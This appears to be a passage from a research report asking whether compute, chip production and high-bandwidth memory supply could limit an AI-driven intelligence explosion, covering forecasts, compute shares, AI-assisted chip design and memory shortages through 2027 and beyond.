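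The other items are also largely guesses. Better data, for instance, might make learning anywhere from 3 to 300 times as efficient. Little historical evidence supports the high end. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, but they know of no much larger measured gain over any period.

Much of past software progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the long first phase of training, than model design did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine learning researchers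 can produce without expertise in other subjects. Automated researchers could presumably do this work too, but generating synthetic data takes compute. Davidson and Houlden list this as a reason their simulation may be too optimistic.

Some skills may require data that nobody has collected. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that the missing data would slow an explosion but not stop it. AI would first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, then design a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. The argument assumes that such an algorithm exists and that AI can find it with the available chips.

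### Davidson's replies to the ceiling argument

In a 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson gave several reasons to expect that the ceiling on research speed with fixed compute is high or does not exist.

Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would raise the ratio of research labour to compute by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust any precise ceiling, but not to expect a higher one, because the formula could be wrong in either direction.

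The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. That is already more than the fivefold ceiling that the manufacturing estimate implies.

But if a brilliant researcher just does the work of many ordinary ones, greater ability doesn't raise the ceiling, since the formula already allows for unlimited labour. The ceiling rises only if better researchers learn more from each experiment. That seems likely up to a point. The survey answers fit it, but they are guesses about differences between people. Faster thinking helps less, because it doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

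Substitution also tends to be easier over longer periods. Davidson draws on the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that a sudden supply of extra workers has too few machines to use at first, but over time businesses invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines, and σ approaches 1. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks rather than decades. However, automated researchers on fixed hardware would be limited to their existing chips, whereas businesses that adapt over decades can also build new kinds of equipment. The AI systems may also need experiments to find out which new research methods work.

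Davidson also gives a deliberately extreme example, in which a company with unlimited AI researchers could replace an experiment by having them work through the neural network's calculations in their heads. This shows that thought can replace experiments in principle, but it wouldn't ease a shortage of chips, because the AI researchers run on chips themselves and would need far more computing than the experiment.

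Davidson also thinks most economic estimates imply an implausibly low maximum speed. Davidson finds a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because unlimited skilled labour could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimise every piece of code. Factories have no close equivalent to some of these savings. But this judgement rests on conversations with AI researchers and Davidson's own reasoning, and it is very close to the claim in dispute. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum speed.

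The last argument is that AI research can advance by several routes, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might rely on small experiments, on better supporting code around existing models, or on having models generate their own training data. This is probably the strongest of the replies, because a company would choose whichever route made the best use of its new labour. But that route would also have to yield enough progress. Davidson and Houlden themselves suspect that improvements made after the main training run have sharply diminishing returns unless the underlying model improves as well. The economic estimates can't settle whether small experiments are enough, because that depends on how AI research works.

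Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a ceiling would barely slow the early stages of an explosion, but it could matter a lot once research labour had grown 100,000-fold.

This reasoning is behind Davidson's estimate of a 10–40% chance that effective training compute increases 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. The estimate does not cover every kind of intelligence explosion, or the chance of AI becoming superhuman. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold increase equals five years of progress. The simulation gives a 60% chance of three years of progress and a 20% chance of ten, which suggests slightly higher odds of five years than Davidson's estimate, as one would expect from a model with no ceiling.

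### The AI Futures Project's model and forecasts

Compute matters more in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, it catches up with the best human researcher in research taste, which means judging what to investigate, choosing experiments and learning from the results. An AI that reaches this point is called a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

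A company in the model needs compute both to train its systems and to run experiments. Its compute supply can grow over time, unlike in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, but growth may slow as chip production, investment or energy reaches its limits. Faster coding helps less and less because experiments are limited by chips rather than by programmers.

Better research taste can get around this limit by making each experiment more valuable. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability faster than the last, without more compute. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, the explosion can stall, delaying superintelligence until more chips are available. Runs of the model range from a takeoff of a few months to a stall of this kind.

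The group's forecasts changed a lot during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, after they had begun using coding speed-ups and revenue as evidence.

The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

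Their main reason was METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic. They inferred from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then kept only the model runs that matched the speed-up, whose median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

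The February date deserves less weight than the broader forecast because it depends on the rare runs that matched the speed-up, which lie at an extreme of the model's range. Lifland and colleagues also could not determine why the model had been so far off. When they required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well, the forecast dates moved later. The simpler extrapolations don't depend on these runs, and most of them still point to 2027.

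These forecasts do not assume fixed hardware, so they do not directly test the claim that software could advance fast without new chips. As of December 2025, the model did not account for AI speeding up chip design and manufacturing. It gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within three years. Lifland raised this to 60% by judgement, largely because AI might by then be speeding up hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

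## The view that hardware supply can itself be sped up

The number of chips a developer can use can grow, and so can the world's total. A developer can rent a larger share of the existing chips, or switch its own from serving customers to research. Over a longer period, AI could help people design better chips and build more of them. On this view, compute may well limit AI research, but the limit would keep rising during an intelligence explosion.

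### A larger share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In September, it released median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Together, these are 18% of the world's working AI compute if chips take one quarter to install, or 24% if they take two.

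If the two companies' share grew by a third each year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, it would rise from 20% to 80% in just under five years. Even if they ended up with every AI chip in the world, a larger share could give them at most a fivefold gain, on top of any gain from growth in world supply.

A third a year is a modest boost, but a single deal can deliver compute much faster. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and renting it required no new chips. Further deals depend mostly on a few owners, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

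Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects compute to become concentrated sooner than in Epoch AI's illustration. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in August 2026, he estimated that the two companies were getting about 30% of the compute added that year. He forecast that they would get 40–50% of new compute in 2027 and control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028.

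Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to around 200. If the two companies took 30%, 45% and 75% of those additions, they would have about 87 gigawatts, less than half the total. They could still have more than half of the computing power, because newer chips do more computing per watt and the two companies would own a disproportionate number of the newest ones. But the forecast depends on them getting about 75% of the 2028 additions, and Patel thought a share that large might be difficult to get.

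The obstacle is price. Compute cost about $10–15 million per megawatt a year, while Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt, so it could afford to outbid almost anyone. But other companies can also make money at $10–15 million by running free open models. Dylan Patel thought the two leaders would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to buy 70% of new capacity. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in July, considers a price 15 times as high by 2028. A company without revenue could hardly compete for chips at that price.

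On 13 November, SemiAnalysis cut its earlier forecasts of spending on AI chips in 2028–2030 by 28–41%, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026). The reasons included slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter financing, both of which would weaken the developers' ability to outbid others. But most of the cut came from lower expected prices rather than fewer chips, so it does not imply a similar fall in the supply of compute.

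Once the leading developers could no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own each year only if the world's supply quadrupled too. Epoch AI says investment would then have to more than double every year. If computing per dollar improved by 30% a year, its historical rate, spending would have to roughly triple annually. From Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy.

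### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer can also move its own chips from other work to research. Dylan Patel's rough breakdown for a leading developer is 50% of compute for research, 10% for training the models it releases and 40% for serving users. Moving the entire 40% to research would raise research compute by 80%.

If the two companies increased their share of the world's compute fivefold and moved all of their serving capacity to research, they would have nine times as much research compute from the same world stock. That is an upper limit, since everyone else would have to stop using AI. If they doubled their share and moved half of their serving capacity, the gain would be about 2.8-fold. The production function with σ at 0.7 and equal weights lets research on today's compute go at most five times as fast as now. A 2.8-fold gain in compute would raise that maximum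 to about 14 times. Reallocation could therefore speed up research a good deal, but a developer can do it only once.

Moving computing power to research would also be expensive. Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a company with 20 gigawatts that moves 2 of them to research. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, the company would give up $200 billion a year, and its shareholders might object. Dylan Patel expects developers to make the move anyway, because a better model should earn more later.

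Dylan Patel also thinks the shift has begun. Anthropic was adding compute every month while its revenue growth had levelled off, so he infers that a rising share of the new chips must have gone to research and training. This is plausible, but weaker demand or lower prices could produce the same pattern.

Developers may be unable to redirect all of the chips that run their models to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude or OpenAI's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developers may not have the power to reassign that compute. It made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

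A chip's design can also restrict its use. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design its new Jalapeño chip for training, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia. This restriction would matter less once AI did the research, because a chip that runs models for customers can run an automated researcher just as well.

### The chip technology and chip production loops

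Taking a larger share of compute doesn't increase the total. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two feedback loops, besides the one through software, that could increase it.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI, which does more chip research. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running the factories, and eventually by mining and transporting the raw materials.

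The table gives Forethought's rough estimates, with the software loop for comparison. The last column shows the estimated chance that a fully automated loop would speed up over time without help from the other loops, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or war.

| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Room for improvement | Chance of speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | A trillionfold | 50% |
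| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many months to make the chips | A millionfold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 100,000-fold | 80% |

Present kinds of chip could provide only about a hundredfold of the improvement in chip technology. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. The figure for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth, and capturing all of the sun's output would add another factor of a billion. None of these limits would matter for years, so the column of delays is more important.

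Forethought is most confident about chip production because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. If robot designs also improve even slightly, each doubling should take less time than the last. Raw materials could become harder to extract, but innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

However, a loop can speed up and still be slow. Suppose robots need three years to double the world's chip factories, and each later doubling takes 20% less time. Three doublings would take more than seven years. Chipmakers' new capacity has recently been doubling about every nine months, though only because of a rise in investment that cannot continue for long. Automated production would therefore have to become very fast to improve on the recent trend.

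Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research comes first because it is entirely virtual and AI developers can record their own work as training data. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on to their apprentices, and its experiments are physical. Chip production comes last because it includes an enormous range of physical tasks and robotics has progressed slowly.

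The order matters because progress in software would affect how the hardware loops begin. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking before software progress levels off. In its bumpy scenario, software stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and progress is fairly slow until the hardware loops speed up. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress, so significantly superhuman AI arrives only after industry expands.

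All three scenarios end with very fast progress, but in the last two, hardware would first limit progress for a long time. The order also affects who is in control, because a developer can run the software loop on its own chips but needs the cooperation of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands for the hardware loops.

### What AI has done for chip design so far

AI already does useful work in chip design. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom, a company that helps others turn their designs into chips. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had taken nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any high-performance chip of its kind. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, the cycle normally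 takes 18 to 24 months, and AI is bringing it below a year.

AI's share of the credit is uncertain. Jon Peddie Research puts the time to tape-out at roughly 16 months, probably because it starts counting earlier. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether OpenAI and Broadcom had used AI extensively or only for parts of the work. SemiAnalysis accepts that AI sped up the design, but also credits a large budget, pragmatic choices and an exceptional team.

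In remarks quoted in Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said his engineers start hundreds of AI agents to check the design for errors, make sure signals arrive on time and reduce circuit area. He cautioned that this is much less straightforward than having agents write software, which they can test by running it.

In November, OpenAI gave more precise results in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. It estimates that changes its models proposed reduced the circuit area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit, which does the multiplications central to neural networks, by about 10%. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. The models cut one multiplier's area by about 15% and its delay from two clock cycles to one.

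OpenAI's models also improved important blocks of AMD's flagship AI chip by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily. OpenAI says the work took less than five months, when it would usually take about a year. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

These gains are real but small compared with the growth in chip output. If an entire processor die shrank by 10%, each silicon wafer would yield about 11% more dies. New capacity has recently been growing by that much about every six weeks. The actual benefit is smaller, because the vector and matrix units are only part of the die, and shrinking the processor doesn't increase the supply of memory.

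The AMD result is more impressive as a rate, since a year's progress in five months is 2.4 times the normal speed. If everything behind the usual 30% yearly improvement in computing per dollar sped up that much, the improvement would be 88% a year. Developers that had run out of headroom could then keep quadrupling their compute each year by doubling their spending instead of tripling it. This assumption is optimistic because it extends the best result on a few circuits to a whole industry, and much of the historical improvement came from manufacturing rather than design.

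Some of the more ambitious projects have yet to produce a chip. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, describes a general-purpose processor that, in tests before manufacture, delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor that carries out instructions strictly in order. On 15 tasks for which AI had not tuned the new design, the advantage was 3.83 times.

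The tools are also spreading beyond the AI developers. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reported that Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip design software, planned to make seven specialised design agents generally available by the end of 2026. The tools' usefulness will depend partly on data, and Huxiu notes that most real designs stay inside the companies that made them. This supports Forethought's expectation that chip research will be harder to automate than software research, though OpenAI's work with AMD suggests that partnerships can overcome the shortage of data.

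### Which delays AI could shorten

All of these results concern design, but Jalapeño also indicates roughly how long the later steps take. OpenAI had working samples running in its laboratory in June 2026 and planned the first deployment by the end of the year. Tape-out must have come before June, so the chip needed at least six months after its design was finished. Even if AI had cut the nine months of design to zero, the whole project would have been at most about two and a half times as fast.

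AI can shorten some of the later work too. OpenAI reported in August that its models had helped get the first Jalapeño chips running and were speeding up programming them. But a factory still has to put each wafer through many steps, and engineers have to run the finished parts long enough to find which ones fail. Better planning can reduce the number of failed attempts without making any one attempt much quicker.

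A better design also takes time to affect the total supply, because it improves only new chips. Suppose the world's stock of compute is on course to triple in a year, and every chip made from today is twice as good. The stock would be 42% larger than otherwise after six months and 67% larger after a year. If the first improved chips took a year or more to design and produce, they would make little difference to an intelligence explosion lasting less than a year. Design changes could do much more for an explosion lasting three or four years.

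The delays are longest for new factories and the machines inside them. Forethought notes that a factory can often start printing a new chip design at once, but an improvement to ASML's lithography machines has no effect until ASML builds the improved machines and chipmakers install them. Construction takes years, and most of the work is physical. Forethought argues that the slowest steps need not set the overall pace, because the faster ones would produce better AI, which would then find ways to shorten the rest. As a very distant limit, it mentions that fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in days. This shows that physics allows rapid copying of something that computes, but it is little evidence of how soon anyone could build a chip factory that way.

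Some of the delay comes from people's expectations. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that a $6 billion investment in chip factories builds enough capacity to make a gigawatt of AI chips every year. If each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year, the chips made over five years would earn more than $1 trillion in that period. Even at the $50 billion that Anthropic has reached, they would earn about $750 billion. Patel found it hard to believe that, with so much revenue available, a shortage of mirrors for ASML's machines could hold the industry back.

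Dylan Patel answered that demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines, had only recently accepted that it should prepare for about 100 machines a year by 2030, and Patel thought the economics justified more. An extra $10 billion for Zeiss would help, but every other supplier in the chain would need extra money too. Patel did not expect this to happen before 2029, because AI developers still earned far less than the industry was investing.

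This part of the limit could ease without robots. Suppliers could start building sooner if AI convinced them that demand would keep growing, or earned developers enough to pay for the expansion themselves. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add about 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027 and that chips may then become the scarcer item, which suggests that the expansion may be needed soon.

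## How scarce high-bandwidth memory is

Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the three companies that make it cannot produce as much as their customers want. In October 2026, SK Hynix said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. The shortage limits how many chips the industry can build. It also limits how much work each chip can do, because memory is the slowest part of a chip when it runs a large model. Whether the shortage would also limit an intelligence explosion depends largely on how far production can rise when buyers offer more money.

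### From wafer to stack

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. A factory prints memory dies on silicon wafers, etches thousands of vertical channels through them and fills the channels with metal. It then thins the dies and bonds them in stacks of 8 or 12, each on a base die that communicates with the processor. HBM is fast because 1,024 or 2,048 data wires connect each stack to the processor, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

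High-bandwidth memory uses a lot of silicon because the vertical channels and extra circuits make each die larger, so fewer fit on a wafer. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of working, only 78% of stacks would work, compared with 94% if each layer had a 99.5% chance.

A Micron executive, in remarks summarised by S&P Global (2026), said that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is rising with each generation. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported a ratio of four. Samsung expects its next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, to have larger dies and more metal wiring steps, which would raise the ratio further.

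TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of wafers and its share of bits, so one can calculate the ratio between the two. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafers per bit, relative to other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
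| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

These ratios are slightly lower than the makers' own, perhaps because other DRAM includes older products that store fewer bits per wafer. The rounding of the shares also affects them.

### Bandwidth and the number of AI workers

Suppose a chip can read 8 terabytes per second from its memory and runs a dense model, which uses all 100 gigabytes of its weights for every token. The chip serves 50 sessions at once, each with a KV cache of 2 gigabytes. To write one more token in every session, it has to read 200 gigabytes, which takes 25 milliseconds, so it writes 40 tokens a second in each session, or 2,000 in all.

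The arithmetic takes much less time. At one byte per weight, the model has 100 billion weights, and each requires a multiplication and an addition per token. An H100 running at its peak speed could perform the roughly 10 trillion operations needed for 50 tokens in about 5 milliseconds. Doubling the memory's speed would therefore double the chip's output, but a processor twice as fast would not increase it.

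The chip's output also depends on how many sessions fit in its memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, enough for 94 sessions in this example.

| Sessions | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second in each session | Tokens per second in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 GB | 13 ms | 78 | 78 |
| 50 | 200 GB | 25 ms | 40 | 2,000 |
| 94 | 288 GB | 36 ms | 28 | 2,600 |

Even with unlimited room for caches, the chip could generate at most 4,000 tokens a second, because each token requires reading 2 gigabytes of cache. Real systems don't reach their peak bandwidth and usually spread a model over many chips. But methods that read fewer bytes per token would raise all of these figures.

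If each session is one AI worker, the maximum number of workers is proportional to the world's total memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in its sales data have a total bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second. If all of them ran the model in the example, they could support about 440 million sessions at once. The real number would be much lower, because developers also use the chips for training and experiments.

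Training and many experiments process large batches of tokens together, so the chips' arithmetic speed limits them more often than memory bandwidth does. But those chips still need high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage would reduce both the number of AI systems doing research and the compute available to test their ideas.

### What AI chips used in 2024 and 2025

Total memory bandwidth shipped grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, somewhat faster than the 3.3-fold a year it found for total computing capacity. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's bandwidth by its quarterly shipments. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI estimated the mix by fitting a curve to six pieces of published evidence, such as the date when the H200 entered mass production. Although HBM was in short supply by 2025, the bandwidth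 available to run AI workers had been growing very fast.

Epoch AI estimates that spending on HBM for AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, while total spending on components for those chips rose from $22 billion to $52 billion. It estimated the cost of each component in every chip, then multiplied the costs by quarterly production. HBM's share of the total rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Allowing for uncertainty in the price of HBM alone, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%. They would overlap only if the costs of the other components were also far from Epoch AI's estimates, in the opposite direction from the price of HBM.

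Newer chips contain more HBM (80 gigabytes in the H100 and 288 in the B300), so its rising share of costs does not by itself show that it is scarce.

Epoch AI's comparison of supply and demand provides better evidence. The four designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. Epoch AI estimated supply and demand separately for each component and allowed for the delay between making a part and shipping the finished chip, about 8 weeks for HBM and 16 for logic. The HBM figure depends on Micron's estimates of market size and on an assumption that the raw materials Nvidia and AMD hold for AI chips are mostly HBM. Errors in these could move the share by several percentage points but could hardly explain the gap between 90% and 12%.

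AI chip designers that need more logic dies can outbid phone makers for them. But almost nobody else buys HBM, so for that they can only outbid one another. Any large increase in HBM supply has to come from new production lines, or from wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM.

### Orders and prices for 2027

All three makers reported in October 2026 that demand was well ahead of supply. SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers that covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Kwon and Park's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026), a Korean report on its earnings call. The agreements normally last five years. They set a range of prices and require deposits, which makes it costly for customers to back out. The company also described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but this claim is weaker because it includes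 demand still under negotiation.

Kwon's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026) reports that Samsung had sold all the HBM it planned to make in 2027, at the prices it wanted, and that customers were still asking for more. Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026) reports that Micron had already sold most of the next year's capacity, and that its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

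TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise by 122%, from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, 2026). At those prices, the HBM for a chip with 288 gigabytes of it would rise in price from about $3,800 to about $8,500.

Production costs account for little of these prices. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Across all its products, the company's revenue was almost five times its operating costs.

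The forecasts also imply how much more HBM the makers will sell. Xu's *高盛存储专家会* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs event in October, reports that a TrendForce expert predicted HBM revenue would grow by more than 230% in 2027, to over $200 billion. If the average price rises by 122%, the makers need to sell only about 50% more bits to reach that figure. TrendForce's June estimates suggest a larger increase. If total DRAM output grew by a quarter while HBM's share of bits rose from 9% to 13%, there would be about 80% more HBM at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

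Either figure is well below the recent growth in new computing capacity, which has been about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose chipmakers add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as the recent trend implies, and the shortage limits growth in new capacity to 50% in 2027. They would add about 50 million in 2027, nearly doubling the world's stock from 53 million to about 103 million. On the recent trend, the stock would grow about 2.6-fold. Actual growth in new capacity could be higher than 50%, because newer processors can do more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory. HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, can also move data faster.

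Expensive memory could also slow the construction of AI data centres by leaving less money for everything else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that the large cloud companies will spend 47% of their capital budgets on memory and flash storage in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 50%. This implies that their spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with forecasts that the industry will add far more data-centre capacity in 2027 than in 2026, so the 68% may be too high. But even a smaller rise in the share spent on memory and flash would leave less for processors, buildings and power.

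### Using less memory per chip

SK Hynix said on a conference call that some customers were planning HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 so they could build more chips from a limited supply. Earlier media stories had named Nvidia as one of these customers, according to Dong's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call.

The same dies make 50% more stacks this way. Each stack still has a full-width connection to the processor, so total bandwidth can rise by up to half with no change in total capacity. In the earlier example, the memory from two chips with 288 gigabytes each would supply three chips with 192 gigabytes each. Together, the three chips would generate about 5,750 tokens per second, compared with 5,200 for the two. They would run 138 sessions instead of 188, because the third chip needs its own copy of the weights, but each session would be 50% faster.

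So the developer would need 50% more processors to get 10% more tokens. The gain would be larger if several chips shared one copy of the weights, as they usually do for large models. The 8-layer stacks also cost 5–10% more per bit, according to TrendForce, because each base die supports fewer layers. SK Hynix expects larger dies in HBM4E to offset much of the lost capacity. Extra processors can partly make up for scarce memory, but they are a poor substitute.

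### When the shortage might end

Memory makers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October, the company still expected the shortage to last until 2030. Samsung, citing several market research firms, expected supply to remain tight in 2028.

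TrendForce forecasts a somewhat shorter shortage. Its expert at the Goldman Sachs event expected DRAM prices to keep rising until the first half of 2028, and new factories to start making a real difference that year. By November, the firm expected the increases to slow well before then. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the firm expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, but only 0–5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. Counterpoint, another research firm, expected prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Prices would still be very high at that point, so stabilising would not mean the shortage was over.

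Others think there could soon be too much memory. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, notes that SK Hynix's new factories at Yongin could add to supply from 2028. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) also points to the risk of overcapacity. Investors seem to share some of this concern. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite record profits, amid fears that spending on AI would slow.

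Memory has a history of such reversals. In early 2023, the industry held 31 weeks of unsold stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Stocks returned to normal by 2024, and a major shortage followed. These reversals happen partly because makers order new factories when prices are high, but the factories open years later, often at about the same time. Howard, a memory analyst at TechInsights, asks whether the present shortage is part of this cycle or whether scarcity could become normal.

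Past forecasts don't help much in deciding. TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns* reported TrendForce's prediction that HBM would make up 10% of all DRAM bits in 2025. The share was about 8% at the end of that year, and there was a shortage instead of the feared oversupply. In remarks on the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, Micron expected the HBM market to grow by about 40% a year and reach $100 billion in 2028. That growth rate implies about $69 billion in 2027, roughly a third of what TrendForce now expects. Most of the difference comes from prices, since the HBM in TrendForce's 2027 forecast would be worth only about $90 billion at 2026 prices.

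The makers also have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because such predictions encourage customers to sign long contracts. They can prolong a shortage, too, by adding capacity gradually. SK Hynix plans to build the shells of its new factories early, but to open the cleanrooms, where production takes place, in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. This lowers the risk of a glut but would make supply slower to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

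A shortage through 2027 seems very likely, because customers have already signed contracts for most of the supply and few new lines will open in time. Forecasts for 2028 and later deserve much less confidence. The reason the shortage ends also matters, because an intelligence explosion would increase demand. If AI companies cut their spending, memory could become plentiful without makers being able to expand production any faster.

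### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same pool of wafer capacity, so makers can shift production between them without waiting for new buildings, and they are already doing so. Kim Taewoo, a Samsung executive, expects HBM to take almost 30% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20%, according to Bu's *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (2026). Industry estimates in the same article show Samsung raising its HBM production from about 180,000 wafers a month to about 250,000.

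TrendForce puts HBM's share of DRAM wafers at 22% for the end of 2026, so switching all the other wafers to HBM would multiply its output by at most about 4.5. Starting from the 30% share forecast for the end of 2027, the same switch could multiply output by at most about 3.3.

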